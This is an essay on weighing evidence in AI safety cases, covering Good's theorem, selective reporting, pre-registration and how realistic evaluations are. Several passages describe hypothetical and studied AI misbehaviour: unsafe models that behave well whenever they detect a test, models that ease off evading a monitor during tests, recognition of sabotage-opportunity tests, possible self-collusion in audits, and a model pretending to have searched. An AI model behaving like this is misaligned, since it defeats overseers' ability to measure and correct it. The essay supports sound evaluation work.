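If the groups stay as they are, nearly all the unsafe models remaining after the first two legs are the 50 that behave well in tests. These might also pass the safeguard tests, perhaps by trying less hard to evade the monitor than they would in real use. The break-even rate for the third leg would then be at least 96%. If the safeguard tests expose 40 of the 50, the rate drops to about 20%.

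### What a fall means for a decision

Carnap's principle of total evidence requires people to use all the evidence they have when they calculate a probability. Under this principle, a developer whose confidence falls from 97.4% to 96.9% after an audit has to use the lower figure, even though leaving the audit out may be tempting. The 97.4% figure is right only for someone who does not know the audit result.

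It is not obvious why a probability based on more evidence should be preferred. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the question back more than a century. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson imagined a card lying face down. The chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3 in 13. Someone then notices a mark on its back, and knows that only 1 in 5 marked cards is one of these. Each probability is correct for its own evidence, so correctness alone gives no reason to prefer the second. The philosopher A. J. Ayer raised the same difficulty in 1957.

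I. J. Good answered it in a three-page note in 1967. He proved that if an observation is free, the expected value of making it and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing straight away. Write f(j, k) for the value of act j in the cases where the observation gives result k, multiplied by the probability of those cases. The theorem then rests on one inequality:

sum over k of [largest f(j, k)] ≥ largest [sum over k of f(j, k)]

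On the left, the person picks the best act for each result, while on the right they have to pick one act for all results. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to tax policy. A government that can set a different tax regime in each state can do at least as well as one that must impose the same regime everywhere.

For the invented models, suppose that releasing a safe model is worth 1 unit, releasing an unsafe one costs 35, and holding a model back is worth nothing. Release is then worthwhile if confidence is above 97.2%. For the 5,545 models that pass the inability tests, the choices are:

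| Audit | Safe | Unsafe | Confidence | Value of releasing them all | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | 5,400 | 145 | 97.4% | +325 | Release |
| Passed | 1,620 | 51.9 | 96.9% | −196.5 | Hold back |
| Failed | 3,780 | 93.1 | 97.6% | +521.5 | Release |

A developer who uses the audit gains 521.5 units instead of 325. A developer who runs the audit but ignores a pass releases models that lose 196.5 units in total. Dropping the leg to keep the higher confidence figure is therefore a mistake, even for a developer who cares only about making a good decision.

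Following the table would also mean releasing the models that fail the audit and holding back those that pass. A developer who cannot accept that should reconsider the pass rates the table is based on.

Good's theorem is about evidence someone could gather, but this developer already has the audit result. According to Torsell, Good replied that existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting the record is itself an observation. The theorem therefore applies if consulting the record takes no money or effort.

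### Choosing which results to show

The theorem concerns one person who decides on their own evidence, but a regulator may see only the results a developer chooses to show. In the version with 200 well-behaved unsafe models, if the developer submits only the inability tests, the regulator will be 95.1% confident when all the evidence supports 88.9%. Requiring developers to disclose failed tests would not help, because the missing result is a pass. The regulator would need a list of every test the developer ran.

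Selective reporting usually hides bad news. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions developers who report dangerous-capability results only for models with safeguards, which can make the models look less dangerous than they would be after a jailbreak. It also cites the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market.

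### When more evidence does not pay

Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" rules out every cost, including time and lost opportunities. In the example, the audit adds 196.5 units across 5,545 models, or about 0.035 units per model, so auditing a model is worthwhile only if it costs less than 3.5% of the value of releasing a safe one. If releasing an unsafe model lost only 20 units, the developer would release every model whatever the audit found, so the audit would add nothing to this decision.

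The money for a second leg might also be better spent on improving the first. Littlewood and Wright asked whether a fixed budget is better divided between a proof and a test or spent on one larger test. If the developer improved the inability tests instead of buying the audit, so that only 1% of plainly unsafe models passed them, confidence would rise to 98.9% with a single leg.

Even free evidence can do harm if the assessor misreads it. Suppose the assessor requires 99% confidence and so would release no model on the inability tests alone. By itself, the audit is 4.3 times as likely to pass a safe model as an unsafe one. An assessor who multiplies the odds after the inability tests by 4.3 gets 99.4% confidence and releases the 1,672 models that pass both legs, about 52 of which are unsafe.

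Good's proof excludes this error because it assumes that people update their beliefs correctly. Ahmed and Salow cite work by John Geanakoplos that traces failures of the theorem to mistakes such as taking a signal at face value. They argue that the theorem can fail even without such mistakes, if people cannot tell exactly what they have learned. In their example, a person glances at an unmarked clock and learns the hand's position only to within one minute. If the hand is at 53, the person can narrow it down to 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. Wherever the hand is, the glance favours the wrong answer about whether its position is odd or even. Other philosophers dispute this description of what the person learns.

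The theorem also requires that the observation does not change the facts the decision depends on. A developer who retrains a model until it passes an audit breaks this condition, because the audit has then helped shape the model.

### Stating in advance what each result would mean

Before running a test, when no one has a result to hide, assessors can check whether a pass might lower their confidence in the safety claim. They need to write down how often they expect safe and unsafe models to pass, and whether a failure would raise their confidence, as it must if a pass would lower it.

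Some reporting standards already include part of this. McCaslin and colleagues, who consulted 23 experts, ask developers reporting chemical and biological tests to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would have falsified their conclusions, and whether they registered these conditions beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a public, timestamped plan before anyone builds the test. However, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. A plan for two legs would also need to state the expected pass rate on the second leg among models that have already passed the first, which these proposals do not mention.

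*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows how to calculate the value of a clean result before running a test. Suppose testers try 520 harmful prompts and the model never gives a harmful answer. If an unsafe model would give one once in 100 prompts and an acceptable model once in 200, the clean result multiplies the odds of safety by about 14. If the rates are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the same result multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

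Kaur also warns against judging an attack method by its success rate on unsafe models. If a method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, its failure is no evidence of whether a model is safe.

Some details in an advance plan could help people misuse a model, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving sensitive material to an independent body that can vouch for it. A fixed plan can also become outdated if a new model has abilities that the planners did not expect.

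### Testing the tests

Kaur points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, that strategy limits what all the tests together can reveal. Because of the 50 well-behaved unsafe models, confidence could not rise above 99.4% even if every safe model passed every test and every plainly unsafe one failed.

Evidence about the shared assumption that models behave in tests as they do in use can raise this limit. Suppose such evidence justified moving 25 of the 50 into the plainly unsafe group. The break-even rate would fall from 36% to 22%, so the original audit, which safe models pass only 30% of the time, would raise confidence from 97.8% to 98.4%.

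Several groups have tried to measure how realistic tests are. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a simulated workplace that closely imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They showed models pairs of transcripts and asked which came from a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could recognise tests that offered a chance to sabotage safety research.

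Souly and colleagues separate suspicion caused by a fake environment from suspicion caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first kind, but the second may be unavoidable because developers rarely give models high-stakes work in practice. That suspicion would not invalidate a test if the task raised the same suspicion in real use.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies automated audits, in which one model plays the users and tools that another model encounters. Before each step of the audit, one copy of the audited model criticised drafts of the step, and another chose the most realistic version. Ahlqvist and colleagues then asked the audited model to compare each audit with a real conversation. If the two were indistinguishable, the model would rate the audit as more realistic half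 the time.

| Audited model | Standard audits rated more realistic | Refined audits rated more realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The refined audits are better but still easy to recognise. Opus 4.8 picked out the real conversation 93% of the time. Realism also affected what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harm more often when it was hidden in routine work, whereas standard audits tended to make the harm explicit and get a refusal.

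The method needs much more computing. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer audits with many branches, they found more worrying behaviour, but the audits were less realistic. Refinement also made some audits stray from their intended subject, especially with GPT-5.5. Because copies of the audited model help shape the audit, a model could in principle collude with itself, though the researchers saw no sign of this.

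In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI used past ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details, instead of invented scenarios. They had a new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled about 99% or more of those from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones.

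Researchers can also check this method's forecasts after release, which gives direct evidence on whether test results carry over to use. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real figures. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst, for using the web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched, was 21 times too low. Overall, the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they did better than that assumption where rates had changed substantially.

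OpenAI reports in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has begun to use the method in its safety reviews. The method suits common misbehaviour much better than catastrophes. Williams and colleagues note that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million.

### Choosing a leg with different weaknesses

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined seven AI safety techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that is more likely to fail but does so in different circumstances from the others. They were writing about protections, but their advice matters even more for argument legs, because adding a poorly chosen leg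 can lower confidence in the safety claim.

Suppose the developer replaces the audit with an analysis of how it trained the model, which does not depend on how the model behaves in tests. In this invented comparison, safe models pass both alternatives equally often:

| Second leg | Safe models that pass | Plainly unsafe models that pass | Well-behaved unsafe models that pass | Confidence alone | Confidence with the inability tests |
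|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 30% | 2% | 100% | 97.5% | 96.9% |
| Training analysis | 30% | 10% | 20% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

The training analysis is the weaker leg on its own, but it is the better addition because it catches most of the models that the inability tests miss. The 20% figure is hard to justify because nobody can easily count how many well-concealed unsafe models a method would expose. Developers could, however, try the method on models they had deliberately trained to hide bad behaviour.

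### Reporting a worst case

Assessors who cannot estimate how many unsafe models would pass the second leg can still report the lowest that confidence could fall, by assuming that they all do. In the original example, 5,400 safe and 145 unsafe models pass the inability tests. If 30% of the safe models and all the unsafe ones also pass the audit, 1,620 safe and 145 unsafe models remain, so confidence in safety is 91.8%.

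Relying on the worst case can block good models. A regulator who did so and required 95% confidence would refuse a model for which the full calculation gives 96.9% confidence. With an audit that safe models pass 90% of the time, the worst-case confidence would be 97.1%.

The problem gets worse in a large safety case, where cautious figures accumulate. Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended adding up the doubts about all the claims in an argument. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the confidence left in the top-level claim was always very low.

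A worst case is also only as reliable as the figure it starts from. If there were 200 well-behaved unsafe models instead of 50, the lower limit after the audit would be 85.3%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster as a warning about unsupported numbers. Managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about how the shuttle's seals would perform in the cold. An assessor who reports 91.8% should therefore also report the 30% pass rate and the assumed number of well-behaved unsafe models, so that anyone who disagrees with either figure can redo the calculation.
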